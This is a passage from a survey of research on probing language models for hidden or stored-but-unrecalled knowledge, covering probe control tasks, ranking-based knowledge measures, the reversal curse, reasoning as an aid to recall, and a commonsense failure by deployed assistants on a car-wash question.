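In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could get the labels right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

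| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random labels. Its extra capacity was therefore used almost entirely to memorise labels, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

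Later work criticised the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table would do well on it because each word always has the same label, whereas a word's part of speech can vary ("love" can be a noun or a verb). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the states came from a model with random parameters. The control score therefore depends on the states as well as the probe.

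A probe is less likely to rely on memorised facts when the test facts are absent from its training data. The bigger risk is that it relies on a cue that carries over to new facts, such as wording that true statements tend to share. To rule this out, a researcher can compare the probe with a classifier given only the text, with the model's own output probabilities, or with a probe trained on a different model's states.

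### Knowledge as ranking

The most careful case for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, let Ω be the set of all pairs made up of one correct answer *a* and one plausible wrong answer *ã*. Let *S* be any method of scoring answers with the model. Then:

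K(q; S) = (1 / |Ω|) Σ 1[ S(q, a) > S(q, ã) ]

The sum runs over every pair in Ω, and the term in brackets is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 if not. K is therefore the share of pairs in the right order. A model's knowledge of a fact is the average of K over all phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 only if every pair is in the right order for every phrasing.

External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct when asked. Their internal method was a linear probe on the model's state after it had processed the question and a proposed answer. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method,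 by more than chance variation would explain.

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, used another model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one. They left out questions it couldn't answer because these might have trained the probe to detect whether the model could answer a question, instead of which answer was right.

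One question for Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Score for "Volvo Buses" | Score for "BMW" | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | almost 0 | 0.761 | 3 of 8 |
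| Same, adjusted for length | 0.001 | 0.873 | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | 0.980 | 0.941 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.024 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. But the question contains the word "Volvo", so a rule that preferred answers repeating a word from the question would also have put all eight pairs in order.

The probe beat the best external method for every combination of model and relation, with an average relative gap in K of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

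For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases (9% of all questions), the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't explain this, because the models produced more than 200 different answers per question on average for the questions about spouses, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 1% of the time.

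But a cue in the wording might explain some of the probe's success. The correct answers used to train the probe all matched the dataset's wording exactly, and the added answers came from the same dataset. If the dataset tends to give full names, the probe could have learned to favour them. A classifier trained only on the text would show how much such cues helped.

The probe also improved accuracy by less than one might expect from a 40% gap. With greedy decoding, the models were right 21.2% of the time on average, and using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

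### A verdict lost at the last step

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They gave a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Of the 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

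A linear probe on its internal states did far better, with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to possible next tokens, and calculated a margin:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin *m* is above zero. It tended to give valid conclusions a higher margin, and ranking the conclusions by margin gave an AUC of 0.887 without any probe. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered "YES" to every conclusion. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one a margin of 2, the model answers "YES" to both, but moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 separates them.

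That one change raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0% on types of argument that the researchers hadn't used to set the threshold. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged. The effect of few-shot prompting on this task therefore roughly matches the interface reading.

In larger models, the probe did only slightly better than the margin. With 4 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.979 for the margin and 0.989 for the probe, and with 8 billion it was 0.980 and 0.989. The 8-billion-parameter model still scored only 84.8% when it answered freely, because 113 of its answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

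A badly placed threshold can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, though. Gekhman and colleagues measured how a model ranks answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. The probe also beat their P(True) score, even though P(True) compares only the labels "correct" and "incorrect" and so ranks answers by the same kind of margin that Villuri and colleagues used.

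Villuri and colleagues also found a more serious problem for probing. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted which conclusions were correct better than a probe did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818. Even in the "YES" or "NO" task, a probe on the smallest model reached 0.817 when the model was given the conclusion without its premises. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.

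To remove such clues, they made a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. Without the moves, nothing distinguished true positions from false ones. For paths of two or three moves, the smallest model's margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe had an AUC of 0.704, a larger gap than in the logic task. For longer paths, both were close to chance. So the internal states sometimes contain more than the output shows, at least in a small model that can only partly do the task.

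All of these tasks supply the information in the prompt, so they show how a model can fail to express a judgement it has just made, but not how often it fails to express a stored fact in the same way. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence on stored facts in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text. For GPT-2 XL, perplexity was about 2.5 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. None of the eight models they tested expressed more doubt in writing when the topic was unfamiliar. But an invented event can also be harder to predict because it is an odd thing to write about, so the ratio doesn't measure factual knowledge alone.

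### Can another model's states do the same job?

If a probe reads knowledge specific to one model, it should work better on that model's states than on another's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The probes used only the state at the end of the question, before the model answered. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers compared a probe on that model's own states with probes on the other models' states.

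Across the full test sets, probes on a model's own states did not consistently predict its mistakes better than probes on another model's states. A probe on Llama's states, for example, could predict Gemma's mistakes because some questions are hard for both. The models' correctness matched on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics questions.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On three sets of factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's states did. This advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onwards, as one would expect if it came from each model's own retrieval of facts. There was still no advantage in mathematics. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model, the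 average advantage on factual questions ranged from zero to 0.034 AUC.

This limits what a successful probe can show. Much of what looks like a model's awareness of its own knowledge is information about the question that any similar model would also have. On factual questions, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy when the questions were reduced to their names and nouns, so familiarity with the subject probably accounts for much of that accuracy. The result doesn't directly contradict *Inside-Out*, whose probe had to choose between answers to the same question and so couldn't succeed by detecting which questions were easy.

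### Answers that a probe can read but the model doesn't give

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers inside models that were about to give wrong ones. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 encyclopaedic questions and focused on the first token of each answer. They called an answer readable if its first token scored higher in the model's middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question.

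The tokens were scored in three ways. With the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to an earlier state, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model. A version that corrects for differences between layers gave 33% to 43%, and a trained probe gave 27% to 31%. A control probe trained on random labels gave 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from picking one of nine answers at random. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so the number of "hidden" answers depends heavily on the method used to count them.

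Ruscio and Thompson then edited the model's final state so that it supported the correct first token as strongly as in a typical success. This produced the right first token in 83% to 92% of failures, but the whole answer was right in only 31% to 38%. The edit requires knowing the correct answer, so it would often work even for a fact the model had never learned. Readable answers were also no easier to recover than unreadable ones.

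A different experiment is more informative about retrieval. The researchers found questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. About three-quarters of the way through the network, they copied the internal state from the successful run into the failing one. This produced the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied the state from a different question. In these cases, much of the difference between success and failure arose before the last quarter of the network, not at the final threshold. The samples were small (18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model).

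### What probes and edits have found about commonsense

Apart from the logic and grid tasks, the evidence on hidden answers so far concerns encyclopaedic facts, many of them obscure. Ashuach and colleagues left commonsense knowledge for later work. Their method may be hard to apply there, because capable models usually give the same answers to questions about everyday facts.

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) studied commonsense judgements in GPT-2 XL, the model that did so badly in Hwang and colleagues' zero-shot test. The model had to label short statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil" or "Furnishings make noise", true or false. On one set of statements, its zero-shot accuracy was 51.3%, about chance, and fine-tuning raised it to 77.1%. Causal tracing found no clear pattern in the original model, but showed that early feed-forward layers mattered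 most in the fine-tuned one.

The tracing results don't establish that fine-tuning added the knowledge. Tracing measures how much a restored state raises the probability of the right answer, and, as Gupta and colleagues recognised, a model that is guessing has little to restore. GPT-2 XL may also have scored poorly because the threshold between "true" and "false" was in the wrong place. Adjusting for its general preference between the two labels raised its accuracy only to 52.9%, but this doesn't rule out a threshold problem. A similar adjustment brought Villuri and colleagues' smallest model to only 55.9%, while a threshold set on real examples brought it to 81%. Ranking the statements by GPT-2 XL's margin between "true" and "false" would be a quick test of this.

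Gupta and colleagues also corrected the fine-tuned model's mistakes by editing a few early feed-forward layers. On new statements from the same set, their best edit fixed 88% of the wrong judgements and made 7% of the right ones wrong. But accuracy on paraphrases of the corrected statements rose only from 33.6% to 37.4%, so the edit evidently changed how the model judged particular sentences more than what it encoded about the facts they describe. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) found commonsense knowledge spread across both feed-forward and attention layers, so the early layers in GPT-2 XL may not be typical.

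The best probing evidence on commonsense comes from *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether models distinguish four kinds of event. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense. *Shades of Zero* (2025), which used the same kind of sentences, had found that people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

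Lepori and colleagues used a simpler method than training a classifier. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in the kind of event, recorded the state at each final full stop, and averaged the differences:

v = (1 / n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the state for one kind of sentence in pair *i*, such as the probable one, and hᵢ⁻ is the state for the other. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's state lay further in the direction *v*. A plain average has much less capacity to learn the task itself than a trained network does.

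Lepori and colleagues then tested these directions on sentences from other datasets. The original impossible events violated physics, but some of the new ones violated biology, such as someone being born with two wings. Some sentence pairs used the same words in a different order, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions distinguished every pair of categories tested at least as well as the probability of the whole sentence did. The researchers also report preliminary evidence that adding the directions to a model's states changes what it writes, which suggests that the model uses them.

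So these models represent the plausibility of everyday events in a form that carries over to new kinds of event, and sentence probability is an unreliable guide to what they represent. But the models may still be able to express what they encode. Sentence probability also depends on how common the words are, and the comparison didn't include the strongest external method in *Inside-Out*, which here would mean asking the model whether each event was possible and comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

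The results were much less clear for models below 2 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL. The small models' sentence probabilities distinguished probable events from inconceivable ones better than the directions did. This is consistent with GPT-2 XL encoding less commonsense knowledge than later models, although it might encode the same distinctions in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

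Plausibility is also broader than any particular fact. A model can encode that fire is an odd way to chill a drink without encoding what might stop someone from adopting a cat. The ranking test from *Inside-Out* would suit a study of such obstacles, since it allows several correct answers. Human raters could judge a list of possible obstacles for each event in ATOMIC 2020, and a researcher could then check whether GPT-2 XL's internal states rank the good ones higher than its output probabilities do.

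## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Evidence that a model stores facts it does not recall is easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what it was trained on. In a 2023 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and pretrained small models only on their biographies. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

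The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as which company Anya worked for, and tested them on the other half. This design is much like Hwang and colleagues' test on unseen entities, but here the researchers knew that every answer had appeared in pretraining.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on people absent from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
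| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person had memorised the text. Given the preceding text of a biography, they predicted the start of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, they could answer nearly all the questions about the first half of the people. But they failed on the second half, and so did a network more than five times as large after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

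Probes suggested why. In a model trained on single biographies, a probe could identify Anya's employer only about 2% of the time until the words just before "Meta", where it succeeded almost every time. The model had apparently attached the employer to everything earlier in the biography, including the birth date and university, and not to her name alone, but the question contained only her name. After training on five reworded and reordered biographies, a probe could read all six details almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

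The models encoded Anya's employer in the first of the four senses of "encode", because the right prompt led them to produce it. Fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 other people did not. Failure after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that a fact is missing, even when the fine-tuning examples are plentiful and ask exactly the right kind of question. Success still shows that the facts were stored, since a model that correctly names the employers of people absent from fine-tuning must have learned them earlier.

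Later experiments make the result look less general. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people with varied biographies and fine-tuned only on questions about these new people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. So a fact doesn't need several wordings of its own if the model has learned from similar facts to attach details to names. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

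In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to memorise invented pairs, such as a person and their mother, joined only by a meaningless symbol. The model then answered 36% of ordinary questions about the pairs correctly. After one pass of fine-tuning on 50 pairs per relation, with a single wording of the question, it answered 76% correctly. In a separate test on 100 invented authors, fine-tuning on one pair was enough to reach about 75%.

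That is close to what the interface reading predicts, since the fine-tuning supplied the meaning of the symbol and the parameters supplied the answers. But the pairs were also easier to retrieve than most details in a biography, because the name was the only thing the model could attach the answer to. The same effect appears faintly in the biographies, where birth dates always came straight after the name and the models got 33% of them right, far more than any other detail.

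### Encoding a fact and knowing it

Calderon and colleagues looked for facts of this kind in 13 commercial and open models. They couldn't inspect the models' training text, so they assumed that it included Wikipedia and built a benchmark, WikiProfile, from the openings of Wikipedia articles. It contains 2,150 facts. The models answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A question's grade is the share of its gradable answers that were correct:

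g(q) = c / (c + i)

Here *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. The two definitions are:

encodes(f): ∃ q ∈ E_f such that g(q) > 0.5

knows(f): ∀ q ∈ Q_f, g(q) > 0.5

E_f is a set of two tests that include the original passage, and Q_f is a set of four questions without it. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∀ means "for every". So a model encodes a fact if it usually succeeds on at least one of the two tests, and knows it only if it usually succeeds on all four questions.

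One of the facts is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The scores below are invented to show how the definitions work.

| Test | What the model receives | Correct answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The article up to the point where it names the bassist | 5 |
| Encoding | The same passage, ending in a question about the bassist | 7 |
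| Knowledge | A question asking who the bassist was | 6 |
| Knowledge | The same question in everyday language | 6 |
| Knowledge | A question asking which band Paterson formed | 5 |
| Knowledge | The same question in everyday language | 3 |

This model encodes the fact, since at least one of the first two scores is above 4, but it doesn't know the fact, since the last score is below 4. Calderon and colleagues would classify the fact as recalled with reasoning if the model reached 5 on the last question when allowed to reason first and stayed above 4 on the others.

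The next table divides the facts that each model encodes into three groups. All figures are percentages of the whole benchmark.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
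| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode nearly all of the benchmark's facts, but they fail to directly recall some of the facts they encode. These make up 26% of the benchmark for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. On these figures, most of their errors come from retrieval rather than gaps in what they learned.

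Calderon and colleagues' figures for the Gemma models suggest that larger models both encode more facts and recall a larger share of them. The paper also concludes, however, that a larger size mainly increases what a model encodes and doesn't necessarily improve recall. The smallest Gemma directly recalls about 6% of the facts it encodes, the 4-billion-parameter version 24% and the largest 47%. The number of unrecalled facts still grows with size, but only because the number of encoded facts increases by more than the number recalled.

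Recall was much worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. This is consistent with obscure facts appearing in fewer wordings, like the facts in the single biographies, though page views are a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

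Rewording a question did not significantly change any model's success rate. By contrast, wording had large effects on BERT, so newer models may be better at interpreting questions.

### Facts learned in one direction

For facts it encoded, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions, such as who the bassist was, but only 74% of reversed questions, such as which band he formed.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this problem and reported an extreme version of it. The paper describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. When the description came before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, the model never succeeded, and it gave the correct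 name no higher a probability than a random one. Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the problem is in using what they learned in training, not in understanding that the two statements are equivalent.

"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar pattern for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could explain the gap, but base Llama models had the same weakness without such training.

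Calderon and colleagues argue that models do store the reversed link but have trouble recalling it. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They reason that if the models had no link from Paterson to his band, they should have done poorly at choosing the band from a list.

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found evidence for another explanation. They fine-tuned chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented facts, then asked the models for the name that matched a description. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

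| Order of the fact in training | Open question | Choice of four names |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

Random guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right. When Lin and colleagues asked several other models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models started with a name at least 70% of the time. A model that learned the name first can therefore use a list of names to recall each person's description and choose the name that matches. A model that learned the description first can't do this, even though it can answer the open question.

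The same strategy would work on WikiProfile. The answer options for the question about Paterson include Love and Money, so a model can start from each band and recall its bassist, which is the direction in which the article states the fact. A correct choice is good evidence that the model encodes the fact in that direction, but weak evidence that it encodes a link from the bassist to the band.

Some evidence also suggests that models store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of invented facts, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. On facts about celebrities, a BERT model reached 86.4% accuracy and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model 45.0%. But accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero if training never hid the name mentioned first in a fact, so that the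 model never had to predict it. A fact and its reverse also produced very different internal states. A linear probe found no consistent relationship that distinguished these pairs from other pairs of facts, though a more complex relationship could still exist.

If a model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries, it may fail a reversed question because it never stored the reversed entry. The encoding tests in WikiProfile can't detect this, since the answer to both is the bassist rather than the band.

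### Why reasoning helps

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, such reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

The gains from reasoning were largest where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, the gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points on obscure facts and 11.3 on popular ones. The models also gave correct answers more consistently, so reasoning was not merely producing a wider variety of guesses. Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, were more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right every time.

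It is surprising that reasoning helps with these questions, since naming a band's bassist involves no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why it helps, using two sets of 1,000 encyclopaedic questions and three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They took up to 100 answers to each question and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. With reasoning on, the same parameters therefore produced correct answers that they had rarely or never produced in 100 attempts without it.

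One reason is that writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from switching on reasoning mode. On the first set, more repetition helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less effective.

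This is unusually clean evidence of stored facts, because the added text contained no information about the question. It also supports Millière and Rathkopf's claim that a model can fail because it does too little computation. But the meaningless text never helped as much as real reasoning.

The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning switched off. These facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of a similar length and recovered most of the gain from reasoning.

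The model generated all of these related facts, so nobody supplied new knowledge. But it may not have recalled the final answer as a stored fact. A list of nine kings rules out nine wrong answers, which might allow the model to infer the tenth. The researchers also kept some statements that mentioned the correct answer without explicitly presenting it as the answer.

Recalling related facts can make a model's answers less accurate if the facts are false. On the first set of questions, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

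Further training might help Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 recall some of the 11% to 12% of facts that they encoded but couldn't recall even with reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, concluded that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that training them further with rewards for correct answers can improve that reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that similar training also improved recall in models that had to answer without reasoning.

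### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

WikiProfile compares a lenient criterion for encoding with a strict one for knowledge. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any test about a fact, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two encoding tests 96% of the time but answer all four knowledge questions correctly only 41% of the time. Because every test is equally hard, this 55-point gap would not be evidence of a difference between storage and recall.

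Real results are not independent, so the true effect must be smaller, but it still appears substantial in GPT-5's figures. GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of the facts it encoded when it had to answer both direct and reversed questions, and 17% when it had to answer only the direct ones. The 17% figure is the better estimate of its recall failures if the reversed entries are separate from the direct ones.

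Success in one direction also seems only loosely related to success in the other. If the two were unrelated, GPT-5 would answer both kinds of question correctly for about 61% of the facts it encodes (0.829 × 0.74), and the actual share is about 65%. If both kinds of question drew on a single fact that was either easy or hard to retrieve, the actual share should be much further above 61%. This fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that a model can often retrieve a fact in one format but not in another.

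Guessing could account for some of the 17%, because the passages in the encoding tests average 116 words and can contain clues. The one about Love and Money mentions the city, the year, the style of music and the other members. Calderon and colleagues selected facts they thought nobody could guess from such details, but relied on a language model to judge this. The smallest Gemma succeeded on only 14% of the facts, so a basic ability to continue a passage plausibly isn't enough for most of them. But a stronger model can make better guesses, especially when the answer is a country or a musical style rather than a little-known name.

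Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended could measure how often it guesses correctly. If GPT-5 correctly completed 20% of those passages, its 95% rate on WikiProfile would need a large correction, but if it completed only 2%, the correction would be very small.

Even when a model isn't guessing, its answer may depend on the passage. The models trained on one biography of Anya would pass Calderon and colleagues' encoding test, because they could complete her biography, but would fail the questions about her. They stored something closer to a memory of a text than to a fact about a person. This counts as encoding in WikiProfile, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the parameters contain the information at all, but it is a weaker finding than "stored but not recalled" suggests.

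### What a commonsense version would need

WikiProfile contains only encyclopaedic facts, and its rules would exclude most commonsense ones. Its builders discarded any fact with a question that had more than one correct answer, which would rule out questions such as "What could stop someone from adopting a cat?"

A commonsense version would have to accept any suitable obstacle, which brings back the problem of stock answers. A test could avoid this by having the model list ten obstacles, checking whether an allergy is among them, and then doing the same for adopting a goldfish. The score would be the difference in how often the model mentions an allergy in the two cases.

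Finding a source passage is harder because no single text taught models that allergies prevent people from adopting cats. Researchers could search the public training data of a model such as OLMo for stories in which someone wants a pet and can't have one, and cut each story off just before the reason. But the remaining text often hints at the reason. If the character has been sneezing since she walked into the shelter, the passage supplies the fact, and the model doesn't have to recall it.

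Replacing the cat with a goldfish in the same story would help measure this. If the model mentions an allergy much more often in the cat version, it is using stored information about cats, whereas equal rates would mean it is probably relying on the sneezing.

Reversed questions would need more care too. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a fact doesn't always produce a question that the original fact can answer. For example, "What could an allergy to cats stop someone from doing?" has many good answers, including visiting a friend who owns cats, and a model that gives that answer hasn't failed to recall the fact about adoption.

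The encoding and knowledge tests should also be equally strict. The simplest design would use four prompts with a story and four without, and report the average score for each set. Any gap between the averages would then reflect the missing story rather than how many prompts the model had to pass. Reasoning would have to be off in both tests, because a model could otherwise work out the obstacle without having stored it.

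There is little reason to expect the same results for commonsense facts as for Wikipedia facts. An obscure band may appear in only a handful of documents that all copy the same article, but people mention allergies and pets in many contexts and wordings. Based on Allen-Zhu and Li's results, that variety should make the link between allergies and pets easier to recall. The hardest facts to recall would be those that people rarely put into words.

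GPT-2 XL, an old model, might be the most useful one to test because it almost never gave an acceptable obstacle in Hwang and colleagues' zero-shot test. If it often completed stories with obstacles that suited the event, and did so less often when the event was swapped, its low score would seem to be mainly a failure of recall. If swapping the event made no difference, GPT-2 XL probably never learned which obstacles go with which events.

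## Commonsense failures in deployed assistants

Most tests of commonsense knowledge require a model to supply a fact, whereas people who use AI assistants more often ask for advice that depends on an unstated fact. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that in a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated attempts.

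The unmentioned fact is that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. A model holds this fact if its parameters encode it, states it if it gives the fact when asked directly, and applies it if it uses the fact to answer a question that doesn't mention it. A model can hold and state a fact but fail to apply it, which is another way for performance to fall short of competence. An answer of "walk" is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact than a wrong answer to a direct question.

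### What a follow-up question brought out

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question in several ways, 20 times each, with the distance changed to 100 metres. With no other instructions, the model recommended walking every time. Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. Jo acknowledges that the follow-up is leading, but it doesn't explain why walking is a problem, so the model probably encoded the fact that the car has to be at the car wash and had failed to apply it.

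Adding background information helped only a little. When the prompt mentioned that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving 30% of the time. This rose to 85% when the prompt instead contained no information about cars but told the model to describe the situation, then the task, the action and the result. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones, as getting the person there. The model did better when it first wrote down something relevant, as happens when reasoning helps a model recall an obscure fact.

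The improvement did not carry over to a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 attempts. When Jo placed the instructions inside an interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model recommended driving in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another. One answer first recommended walking, then reasoned correctly that the car had to be there.

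Jo blames this on the product's prompt, which encouraged the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. That explanation fits the answer just described but not most of the others. Across the 40 attempts with the long prompt, only seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so in most cases the model didn't reach that fact. Four of the six correct answers recommended driving without mentioning this requirement.

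### A benchmark of impossible tasks

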